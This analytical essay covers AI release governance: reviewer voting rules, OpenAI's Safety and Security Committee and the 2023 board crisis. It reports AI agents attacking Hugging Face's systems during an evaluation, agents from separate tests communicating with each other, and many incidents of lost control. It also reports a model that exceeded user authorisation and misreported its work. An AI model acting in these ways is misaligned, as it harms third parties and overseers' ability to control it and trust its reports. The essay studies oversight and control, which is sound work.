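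Advice can produce any of these results, because the executive who receives it decides how many reviewers must be satisfied. He might wait for all three, or he might go ahead as soon as one is satisfied, in which case he releases 48.8 percent of unsafe models. An executive who looks for a favourable opinion is therefore more likely to release an unsafe model with three advisers than with one.

Adding veto-holders soon blocks many safe models. With seven reviewers who can each block a release, only 69.8 percent of safe models get through. If a release can go ahead despite one objection, 95.6 percent of safe models get through and about 0.04 percent of unsafe ones, which is better on both counts than three reviewers with individual vetoes. Sah and Stiglitz show that, in general, the best number of required approvals rises as a committee grows, but by less than one for each new member. A developer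 that gives one more person a veto after every incident raises the number by a full one each time, which is more than this result supports.

### When every reviewer reads the same report

These figures assume that the reviewers make their mistakes independently. They may not, because testing a frontier model is expensive and the company may produce only one evaluation report. Suppose that half the time all three reviewers rely on that report and so reach the same verdict. They then act as a single reviewer, who passes 20 percent of unsafe models. With individual vetoes, the overall share of unsafe models approved rises from 0.8 to 10.4 percent, the same as for a majority vote among independent reviewers.

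| Rule for three reviewers | Unsafe models released, independent reviewers | Safe models released, independent reviewers | Unsafe models released, shared report half the time | Safe models released, shared report half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approval is enough | 48.8% | 99.99% | 34.4% | 97.5% |
| Majority vote | 10.4% | 99.3% | 15.2% | 97.1% |
| Any reviewer can block | 0.8% | 85.7% | 10.4% | 90.4% |

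Extra reviewers can't solve this. Even a hundred of them would let through 10 percent of unsafe models if they all relied on the same report half the time. Funding a second evaluation by people who didn't write the first would help more than adding another signature. *Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems* (2021) points out that majority voting has the same weakness.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed a rule much like the one in this example, as part of its principles for reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. A head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist should each be able to veto a training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). All three should review the same safety case.

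The principles include a partial remedy. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague first writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the safety case and estimating the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. If this reduced the share of cases in which the three executives rely on the same evidence from half to a tenth, 2.7 percent of unsafe runs would get through instead of 10.4 percent.

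Another worry is that two of the three veto-holders lead research. If they approved everything, the head of safety would be the only real check, and the figure would return to 20 percent. OpenAI wants to count safety cases and incident response in the performance reviews of the leaders responsible for training, which should give them some reason to be careful. It said it was still putting all these recommendations into practice.

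Reviewers may also behave differently when each can block a release. Suppose one reviewer finds a fault in a model that she knows both her colleagues have passed. If nine models in ten are safe, and the three reviewers are as reliable and independent as in the first example, the chance that this model is unsafe is only about 7 percent. She might reasonably conclude that she has made a mistake, and keep quiet. Such reasoning may help explain why unanimity can do worse than majority voting on both kinds of error, a common result according to *Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems*.

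Sah and Stiglitz argue, more optimistically, that reviewers will follow their own evidence if those reviewers pass more than half of good projects and fewer than half of bad ones. But they compare following the evidence only with voting against it, and leave out the reviewer who approves everything. A company can make reviewers less likely to keep quiet about bad results by asking each one whether the model passed her own tests, and leaving the release decision until later.

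If each reviewer sees only the models that the previous one has passed, the company saves some work, but Sah and Stiglitz expect this arrangement to cause the longest delays. They give patent races as a case where competition makes delay harmful, and releases of AI models are similar. The saving is also small when most models are safe. In the example, three reviewers working in sequence would average 2.7 reviews per model instead of three, so they might as well work at the same time.

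It is unclear how reliable these calculations are. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) refers to a 2012 study in which Csaszar tested the theory's predictions with data from mutual funds. A fund's mistakes eventually show up in its returns, but a safety reviewer's wrongful refusals are much harder to count because nobody sees how the withheld model would have behaved. A designer therefore has to guess the error rates, so the comparisons between rules are more reliable than the exact percentages.

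### Why the right to decide may change so little

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why people with the right to decide often approve whatever is proposed to them. In its model, a subordinate, such as the company's management, investigates the options and proposes one, and a superior, such as a board committee, makes the final decision. Their aims partly differ. Each can spend time learning how good the options are, but neither is sure to succeed.

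If the committee has learned the facts, it chooses the option it prefers. If it hasn't, it approves management's proposal because it expects that to be better than anything it could pick blindly. Its formal authority therefore changes the outcome only when both sides know the facts and disagree. If management knows the facts 90 percent of the time, the committee knows them 10 percent of the time, and the two disagree in 20 percent of cases, the committee's authority changes fewer than two decisions in a hundred. That number would double if the committee learned the facts twice as often, but a more strongly worded charter wouldn't affect it.

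Suppose management withholds a fact that should rule out the Monday release. If the committee discovers such facts one time in ten, and approves whenever it finds nothing, it can stop only one such release in ten, whatever powers its charter gives it. Part-time overseers, such as the members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, are especially vulnerable to this problem.

Overload weakens oversight because a superior has less time for each decision, and urgency weakens it too. Aghion and Tirole note that directors who get involved only when the documents arrive usually have to accept the annual report as it stands. The same could easily happen to a committee that receives its briefing on the Friday before a Monday launch. Sharing the work among several overseers doesn't necessarily help, because each does all her own checking but gets only part of the benefit. Under some assumptions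 about how much effort checking takes, they learn less between them than a single overseer would.

In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole describe how an uninformed superior can still use her authority. If she knows that one of the options would be harmful, but not which, she can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate shows, with information she can verify, that his proposal isn't the harmful one. A safety committee could similarly refuse every release until it had the raw data and complete results from an agreed list of tests. Sign-off has an advantage over a veto here, because the committee can just withhold its signature until it gets the data. It still won't learn about a danger that nobody thought to test for.

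In the model, a subordinate whom nobody can overrule also has a stronger incentive to find out the facts, because he knows he can act on them. This suggests a reason to give safety staff more than an advisory role, since a safety team that expects executives to ignore its findings may rationally do less testing. But Aghion and Tirole find that the superior makes less effort once she has given the decision away, so executives might pay less attention to safety after handing a veto to somebody else.

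### What a veto may cost

A veto can affect who gets the job. A chief executive may be willing to appoint a sharp critic as an adviser, since she can't stop anything. If the post carries a veto, he has a motive to choose someone more agreeable. The designer is then comparing a critic without a veto to an agreeable candidate with one. Suppose the critic would spot 80 percent of unsafe models, while the agreeable candidate would spot 30 percent and block all of those. The critic would stop more unsafe models if the executives heeded more than three in eight of her warnings.

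This is a serious objection to letting the chief executive fill the post, but a weaker one to the veto itself, because independent directors could choose the holder instead. Spreading the choice among several people has some theoretical support. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, conclude that the quality of appointees varies more over time when the power to appoint them is more centralised. One chief executive might choose an excellent safety officer and the next a poor one.

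The critic's advantage also depends on executives listening to her. If a new chief executive heeds only a tenth of her warnings, she stops 8 percent of unsafe models, far fewer than her agreeable rival would stop with a veto. So advice is more vulnerable than a veto to a change of chief executive, unless the new one can also replace the veto-holder.

Another objection is that everyone else may leave safety to the person with the veto. Engineers under pressure to finish a model may decide that finding its faults is her job. They may also tell her less. Aghion and Tirole find that a subordinate may keep useful information to himself when his aims differ enough from those of a superior who can overrule him. An engineer might mention a worrying test result to an adviser but hesitate to tell someone who could cancel six months of his work.

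A company can reduce both risks by making the people who build a model responsible for showing that it is safe, as OpenAI's principles do for training runs. Writing the criteria in advance also helps. In Aghion and Tirole's own model, closer supervision discourages initiative, but they distinguish this from a model in which both sides know beforehand what counts as misconduct, and closer supervision makes the subordinate behave better. Engineers who know which test results would lead to a refusal can work towards passing. They have more reason to hide things if the veto depends on one person's unexplained judgment.

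A veto-holder may also save her power for extreme cases. Blocking a release that everyone else has approved uses up goodwill, and she may suspect that she can do it only once. Aghion and Tirole describe a superior who can stop a project after it has begun, but who loses a lot by doing so. She intervenes only when she expects to lose more by letting it continue. A safety officer in the same position would let moderately dangerous models through.

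Some restraint in using a veto is useful, since subordinates make more effort when they expect a superior to intervene only in important matters. For moderate problems, though, a company needs a milder way to refuse. A reviewer whose signature is required can say that she hasn't finished, which is much easier than confronting a group of colleagues who have finished their work. With automatic rules, she doesn't even have to say that. Under OpenAI's principles, for example, a training run should pause by itself if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time.

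A company can also stop a release without a veto. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over security concerns that its own researchers had raised (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). Beaumont does not mention a veto. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". This shows that advice can work when executives are receptive, as OpenAI's were. They had paused training of the company's most advanced models the week before, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, was calling for a slowdown. Formal power can fail under pressure, as when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023 and he returned four days later (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

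### Which form suits which decision

Advice suits decisions that come up often and are easy for the company to reverse, such as a small change to a model already on sale. It is also reasonable when executives share most of the safety team's goals and have time to read its findings. It works poorly for a launch when the company's next funding round depends on the date, because executives then have the most reason to disregard the advice.

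Joint sign-off is better for planned steps where a mistake would be grave or permanent, such as publishing a model's weights, starting a very large training run or giving a model wide access to the company's systems. Two or three signatories are probably enough if they draw on separate evidence. If a company wants many more reviewers, it should let a release go ahead despite a single objection, provided the objector can take her case to the board.

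A veto suits cases where overseers can't examine every decision, or where a danger appears after work has begun and there is no time to collect signatures. The veto holder needs her own source of information, enough time to use it, and protection from dismissal by the executives she may have to block. If the company won't provide these, a well-informed adviser is likely to stop more unsafe models than a veto holder would.

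## Placing a veto above management: OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can stop a model that the company's safety staff, executives and board have all agreed to release. It belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, so its members don't work for the chief executive. In October 2025, when OpenAI was trying to avoid objections to its restructuring from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it promised to keep the committee at the Foundation. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains most of the terms, and the Delaware Department of Justice published a similar list the next day.

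### How the agreements build the veto

The Foundation appoints the directors of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group, as long as it holds the Class N stock, and only the Foundation's board can decide to give up those shares. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell material parts of its business, issue more Class N stock or, with some exceptions, create any other shares that vote on directors. Without these rules, management and investors could create a rival class of voting shares and take over the company's board.

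On safety and security issues, both the SSC's members and the company's directors must consider only the mission. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. This duty doesn't require caution. Although a director couldn't vote for a launch because a delay would cost a billion dollars, she could vote for it because she thought the model would help companies defend themselves against hackers, or because a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead.

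The memorandum requires a contract between the company and the Foundation that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. The committee can also require safeguards, including halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. Without that provision, executives could answer any objection by pointing out that the model had passed the company's tests.

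If the committee doesn't act, a model release normally stays blocked when it requires the committee's approval, but goes ahead when the committee only has the power to halt it. Which rule applies at OpenAI depends on the contract, which the company had to send to California's attorney general but has not published.

The agreements are also unclear about whether the committee can stop training. It oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", which should include training runs, but its explicit power to halt covers only releases. The committee would probably have to rely on the unpublished contract to stop a training run or withdraw a model from internal use.

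The Foundation's directors are best placed to weaken the committee. They set out its authority in a September 2024 resolution, which is also unpublished. OpenAI must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to that authority, but it doesn't need his consent. Abolishing the power to halt releases would plainly break the memorandum, under which the committee "will continue to have" that power, but adopting a narrower view of what counts as a safety issue might not.

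Replacing the committee's members could be even easier. The memorandum names the first chair and restricts who can succeed him, but has no rule on how the Foundation's board appoints or removes members. The board could therefore install a more agreeable chair without changing the committee's authority. Delaware's attorney general is entitled to advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might include such a move.

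### What the chair hears and who helps him

The SSC's chair must sit on the Foundation's board and not on the company's. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has chaired the committee since before the restructuring. He can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as an observer. He also receives all the information the directors regularly receive, and anything else they receive about safety and security.

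These rights are useful but depend on what management tells the directors. Suppose the head of safety objects to the Monday release described earlier and the executives overrule her. Kolter would hear about the dispute when the directors do, but his observer rights don't entitle him to know about it if the executives never take it to the company's board.

Another clause could help the committee get staff and information. OpenAI Group must give the Foundation, free of charge, the services and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, including access to research, models and employees. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could in principle ask for ten engineers and the raw results of every safety test, and the company couldn't refuse if the Foundation's board backed the request. The Foundation's directors therefore share the responsibility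 if the committee has too few staff.

The committee's chair, Kolter, is also well protected from investors. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), holders of two-thirds of the company's votes can dismiss its directors, though the other shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Shareholders angry about a blocked release could therefore vote some SSC members off the company's board, but not off the Foundation's, and Kolter isn't on the company's board.

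### Two formal requests for delay

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony on 12 May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conduct as a nonprofit. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the transcript, in which Kolter described two occasions when the committee "formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions it had asked for information or more data before its final review, and that this had also held up a model. He said nobody had pushed back.

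His account suggests that releases wait for the committee, because a request for data before a "final review" could delay a model only if the company held the model until that review ended. In practice, the arrangement may work more like a sign-off than a veto.

Kolter's evidence also fits the idea that reviewers find it easier to say they haven't finished than to refuse approval. The committee seems to have caused more delays by asking questions than by formally objecting. Anyone designing such a committee should protect this informal power, for instance with a rule that pauses the review period while the committee waits for an answer.

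It is harder to judge how much the delays achieved, because the models, the reasons and the length of the delays are not public. The dates are not public either, so the committee may have made one or both formal requests before the 2025 agreements took effect. The lack of resistance could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays they could easily accept. A few weeks' wait for a minor model would be a weak test of its authority. Even so, two formal requests are better evidence than a charter alone, because the executives now know that the committee is willing to make them.

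### Who decided on the two Astra models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, within days of confirming that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. According to InternetUA, a Ukrainian site summarising a TechCrunch report, the SSC has the final say over whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra. If that is right, the committee either approved the model or chose not to stop it. There is no known public record of a vote, the evidence the members read or any conditions they set.

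This is a serious gap, because Astra was the release where the committee's independent judgment mattered most. Executives were developing the standard for a Critical model and applying it at about the same time, as Not For Private Gain complains. An outside committee that can go beyond the company's thresholds is a good answer to that problem, if it uses that power. Christiano had no vote on the initial release, since he joined the committee the following week.

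Later that month OpenAI withheld its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain said the model fell short in staying within the scope of what users had authorised and in how it reported its work to them. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and avoiding "laziness", meaning giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness.

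CBS News reports this as the company's decision and doesn't mention the SSC. Management may have applied its own standard before the model reached the committee, or the committee's questions may have exposed the problem. Who inside OpenAI made the decision isn't public, so the decision shouldn't count as a use of the veto or as proof that OpenAI doesn't need one.

The same uncertainty applies to September's pause in training and evaluation. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) presents the pause as the company's own step, again without mentioning the committee. Both decisions look good, but OpenAI's executives were unusually receptive at the time, and under investigation in California. A committee above management exists mainly for times when executives are neither receptive nor under investigation.

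### The Hugging Face incident as a test of oversight

The committee's hardest test so far came in July 2026, when about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction, attacked Hugging Face's systems during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days, and nobody was proposing a release at the time. Not For Private Gain assembled the sequence of internal decisions from press reports and OpenAI's disclosures.

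| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | An OpenAI team noticed agents from separate tests communicating with each other, but didn't understand the significance |
| 27 June | Staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI patched it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations |
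| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which it had also reported to the police |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation |

OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own models were behind the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs of trouble for weeks, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

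A safety overseer would have wanted to hear about two of these decisions. On 27 June someone judged that an evaluation linked to suspicious activity could continue, and on 7 July, three days after agents had crashed a server, someone restarted testing. It isn't public whether the SSC knew about either decision or had been told about the earlier failures to keep agents contained. All that is known is that OpenAI later gave the committee oversight of its investigation.

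A stronger power to halt releases would have made no difference. The agreements don't require anyone to tell the committee about incidents during testing, and the chair's observer rights help only once the news has reached the company's board. If staff had reported the June finding to Kolter within three days, the committee would have had more than a week before the attack to ask basic questions, such as why OpenAI wasn't running its usual monitors on the agents.

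The committee might have accepted the staff's view that the evaluation could continue. A few part-time directors can't review every engineer's decision to restart a test. But requiring staff to report a short list of events within a day, whatever they think of the danger, would add little work. The list should include any sign that a model has got out of its test environment.

Whether incidents are reported to the committee matters more because there were allegedly so many. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The committee may well have known about more than those 27, but OpenAI hasn't said so.

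### What changed, and the lawsuit

OpenAI said in August that it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* (2026), a Russian report on the company's Control Room, adds that any research task in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety case. If the Control Room fails, frontier research models can't run until it is working again, just as a model that needs a sign-off can't run until it gets one.

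These changes are improvements, but they mostly strengthen management's control over its models. As far as is known, none of them gave the SSC a right to be told promptly about incidents or a clear power to stop training.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November. A year earlier, he had accepted the Foundation's committee as a safeguard. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), he called the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to the technical and independent reports,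 the stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions.

Pusateri has a point, since Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations' systems. But OpenAI's overseers had promised to watch for this problem, even if every developer shares it.

The complaint's first page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not the 2025 memorandum, so the suit may not settle whether the Foundation's directors did their duty. Not For Private Gain argued in 2025 that the attorneys general could intervene if the SSC failed to halt a dangerous release for commercial reasons. That theory is untested, and it would be hard to apply here because the harm came from testing rather than a release.

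The fines are unlikely to worry OpenAI. Xinhua reports a penalty of $2,500 per defendant for each proven violation, so each defendant would owe $200,000 if a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each. Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and he wants a judge to order changes in how it works. An order about testing could do more than the committee's veto to prevent a similar incident.

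### The critics' case against the committee

Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the two advocacy groups whose staff wrote Not For Private Gain's September report, doubt that the committee is independent and well informed enough to oversee OpenAI. They welcome Kolter's testimony but think the Foundation may lack the staff and access it needs.

Their first complaint is that the same people run both organisations. When they wrote, Kolter was the only Foundation director who didn't also sit on the company's board, and OpenAI had promised a second within a year. Christiano's appointment on 9 September came more than six weeks before that deadline. He attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer, according to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* (2026).

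The wording of the promise leaves a small doubt about whether Christiano's place on the board fulfills it. Delaware's version requires two directors, including the SSC's chair, who don't serve on the company's board, and Christiano is clearly the second. California's requires "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, one of the existing directors should have left the company's board, and none has. If it means anyone on the Foundation's board at the deadline, Christiano qualifies. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a hostile review of OpenAI's first year under the agreements, accepts that he qualifies.

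It objects that the change was too small. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards, so every SSC member apart from Kolter and Christiano is also a director of the company the committee oversees. If the committee has four or more members and decides by majority, those two can't stop a release by themselves.

Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. The two bankers who joined both boards in July 2026 run companies that Not For Private Gain describes as significant OpenAI customers. The *Report Card* notes that Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. A customer may want a new model quickly, but it would also suffer if an unsafe one attacked its systems, so these ties don't all favour release.

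Besides its existing stake, the Foundation holds a warrant that gives it more shares if OpenAI's stock rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the SSC towards speed. The warrant is a weak incentive to rush any single release, since a month's delay hardly matters over 15 years, but it adds to the Foundation's existing interest in avoiding a long halt.

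The complaint about staff is more serious. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help it oversee the company, although the Foundation had hired people to give away money. In September the Foundation still had no chief executive. At the *Musk v. Altman* trial, Taylor said the for-profit company does the AI research and "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

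Taylor's division of labour makes sense for research, because the company has the models and the engineers, but it doesn't work for oversight, because the committee has to rely on the company for information. The Foundation could afford to hire analysts for the committee. It said in March that it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, and ten analysts at $1 million each would cost 1 percent of that.

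Christiano brings some of the missing expertise, though one more part-time director can't replace a staff. He worked on OpenAI's technical staff from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop a widely used method of training models from human feedback. He puts the risk of losing control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three, which he stresses are subjective estimates. He wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the committee's other members and OpenAI's leadership take these issues, but he asked the rest of the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

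Outside assessors could become another source of information. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on the day California sued, announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. In September, Altman had promised such evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

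The assessors would be most useful to the SSC if they could take a worrying result directly to Kolter without management's permission. They could then give the committee a second opinion, which it can't easily produce itself.

The critics' remaining complaint, about secrecy, is the easiest to fix. OpenAI has published neither the contract behind the committee's approval right nor the 2024 resolution that defines its authority, so outsiders don't know what OpenAI counts as a safety or security decision. Not For Private Gain asks, for example, whether the committee had any say over the company's contract with the Pentagon. Even the Preparedness Framework did not mention the committee's power to halt releases when the groups reviewed it in September, so an engineer who thought executives were about to make a dangerous mistake would not learn from it that the committee could stop them.

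### The missing annual report and a stock market listing

OpenAI also promised to publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards its mission. The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, so the first report was due by about the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain found none in September, and there was no news of one by 4 December. OpenAI may have published it quietly, but that seems unlikely for a report meant to reassure the public. If no report exists, OpenAI has failed to keep one of its most easily checked promises.

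The report would be the natural place to list the committee's decisions. For each model, OpenAI could give the date of the review and say whether the committee approved the release, asked for changes or delayed it, and for how long. These details would not help a hacker or a competitor much, and people could follow the committee's decisions from year to year instead of relying on a few sentences of court testimony.

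A stock market listing wouldn't automatically end the Foundation's control. The Class N shares would keep their rights unless the Foundation agreed to change them. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or a material cut in those rights, and he can hire experts at its expense to review the proposed change. The memorandum doesn't give him a veto, so if he objected he would have to go to court. A coalition that includes the Economic Security Project has asked him to examine, before any listing, whether the Foundation is independent enough.

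Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that both the Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights would survive a listing. The contract deserves more attention than the shares because the memorandum protects it less. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before weakening the Class N shares, but it only has to send him material amendments to the contract "promptly", which could mean after it has made them.

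New shares would also make it easier for investors to remove directors. Dismissing a company director against the Foundation's wishes takes two-thirds of the votes. Because the Foundation holds about 26 percent of the stock, other holders would need about 90 percent of the remaining votes. If a listing and later share sales cut the Foundation's stake to 20 percent, they would need about 83 percent. That would still be hard to reach, and the Foundation would choose the replacement.

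If OpenAI listed its shares, it would have to describe its governance in a public filing, as Anthropic and SpaceX did. Investors would want to know who can block its most valuable products, so the filing could give the public its first detailed account of the contract on which the committee's approval right depends.

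## When a board removes a chief executive: OpenAI in November 2023

The Safety and Security Committee has little practical power unless OpenAI's directors can dismiss a chief executive who defies it. The directors dismissed their chief executive in November 2023, six months before the committee existed. They had the legal right to do so but reversed their decision within five days.

### The board and its case

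In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit governed the whole organisation, including the for-profit business that Microsoft had funded. Its board had six members: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and chairman; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The independent directors held no equity (OpenAI, 2023). Microsoft had no vote, so four directors could remove Altman without asking any investor.

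McCauley testified in *Musk v. Altman* that she had believed the nonprofit was "structured to resist pressure from investors" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). But the board also depended on executives to keep it informed, and she said the directors came to doubt what Altman told them. Toner testified that she learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026).

Sutskever had considered replacing Altman for at least a year. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial record of his testimony in October 2025, he says he was waiting for a board majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors then left in quick succession, which gave him that majority. The board had always had the power to remove Altman, but it could use that power only because these directors had left.

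At the independent directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions.

### Five days

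Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, reports that Sutskever and the three independent directors signed the dismissal on Thursday 16 November. They announced it on Friday. They said in their statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. They made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, expecting him to stay on as an employee. Brockman quit that day. Three others then left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

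Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had no warning. Within 24 hours, according to The American Bazaar, Microsoft had done the legal work for a new subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI staff who wanted to follow them.

Over the weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that he opposed it and that the other directors were "a lot more supportive". Toner publicly disputed this, in a reply quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, and denied having arranged the call between the two companies. Either way, discussing a merger with a competitor a day or two after the dismissal suggests that the directors had no firm plan for running OpenAI without Altman.

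On Sunday the board said it stood by its decision, and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. By then Murati was trying to bring Altman back. They exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning, which suggest she had tried to rehire him while she was in charge.

On Monday employees sent the board a letter threatening to resign and join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft. More than 750 of about 770 employees signed it within days. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever signed too. Nadella had offered jobs to all of them.

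The board agreed on Tuesday 21 November to take Altman back. Under the terms OpenAI announced, D'Angelo kept his seat, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him, with Taylor as chair. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board, and the new board promised an independent review.

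Altman testified that he returned at the board's invitation. Musk's lawyer suggested that Altman's conditions for returning had included removing the original directors and vetting new ones with Nadella's approval, according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*. The jury saw texts in which Altman and Nadella discussed new directors. Even if Nadella had no veto, the chief executive and the largest investor both discussed who would oversee the company.

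### Why the directors gave in

The directors gave in because nearly everyone who could run the company was prepared to leave, not because anyone overrode them. WilmerHale, the law firm that carried out the review, later concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion when they removed the chief executive.

OpenAI's employees had a financial reason to want the crisis over. Many held equity, and the company was preparing to let them sell some of it to outside investors, reportedly at a valuation of about $86 billion. A collapse would have ended that opportunity. How much this mattered is hard to tell, because loyalty to Altman and anger at the board would also have led employees to sign the letter. Sutskever said under oath that he wasn't worried about losing his equity that weekend, although by 2026 he put his stake at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v.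 Altman live updates* (2026). Once most people had signed, even an employee who distrusted Altman had little reason to stay at a company that most of the staff might leave.

Microsoft made the threat credible. It supplied OpenAI's computing power and had invested $13 billion over five years, so it could offer the staff salaries and the computing power to continue their work. Nadella testified that Microsoft would still have had a position in the technology if OpenAI had imploded, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

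But Microsoft also depended on OpenAI. Nadella feared a mass departure, which The American Bazaar quoted him as calling "obviously bad for Microsoft", and he wanted to keep Altman's team away from Google and Musk. The directors could have used that fear to bargain for time. Instead, Nadella heard about the dismissal afterwards and couldn't get a clear explanation.

Microsoft's offer also undermined the board's last resort, which was to let OpenAI collapse. According to Sutskever, when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, Toner replied that this could be consistent with the mission. In principle she was right, since a nonprofit whose purpose is to benefit humanity may have to close a dangerous business. But closing OpenAI would have made little difference to safety if its researchers had resumed the same work at Microsoft a few weeks later, with no nonprofit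 above them. By Monday the directors were in effect choosing whether Altman would work under a nonprofit board they had helped to negotiate or at Microsoft without one.

The board made all this worse by not disclosing its evidence. The directors accused Altman only in general terms. On Friday they said he had lacked candour, and on Sunday they said his lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. Meanwhile, McCauley heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup". Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*.

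The directors may have kept quiet because they couldn't yet prove much. The memo named several people who could have confirmed or denied its claims, but Sutskever didn't speak to any of those he was asked about, and he didn't recall the directors discussing contacting them. One allegation was that Altman had said GPT-4 Turbo could skip review by the safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft. Sutskever admitted in 2025 that he didn't know whether the model had gone through that review. Publishing the screenshots would also have exposed Murati as their source.

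### What a different charter could have changed

| What weakened the board | What a charter could have done | What it could not have done |
|---|---|---|
| Staff could resign together | Very little | Make them stay; California law voids most non-compete agreements |
| Microsoft could supply computing power and jobs | Required the board's approval for any contract that made OpenAI dependent on one supplier | Bind Microsoft, which would have needed a contract |
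| Directors relied on executives for information | Given them their own staff and lawyer, and safety reports direct from the reviewers | Ensure that they asked the right questions |
| The interim chief executive changed sides | Required an emergency successor who had agreed to serve | Guarantee the successor's loyalty |
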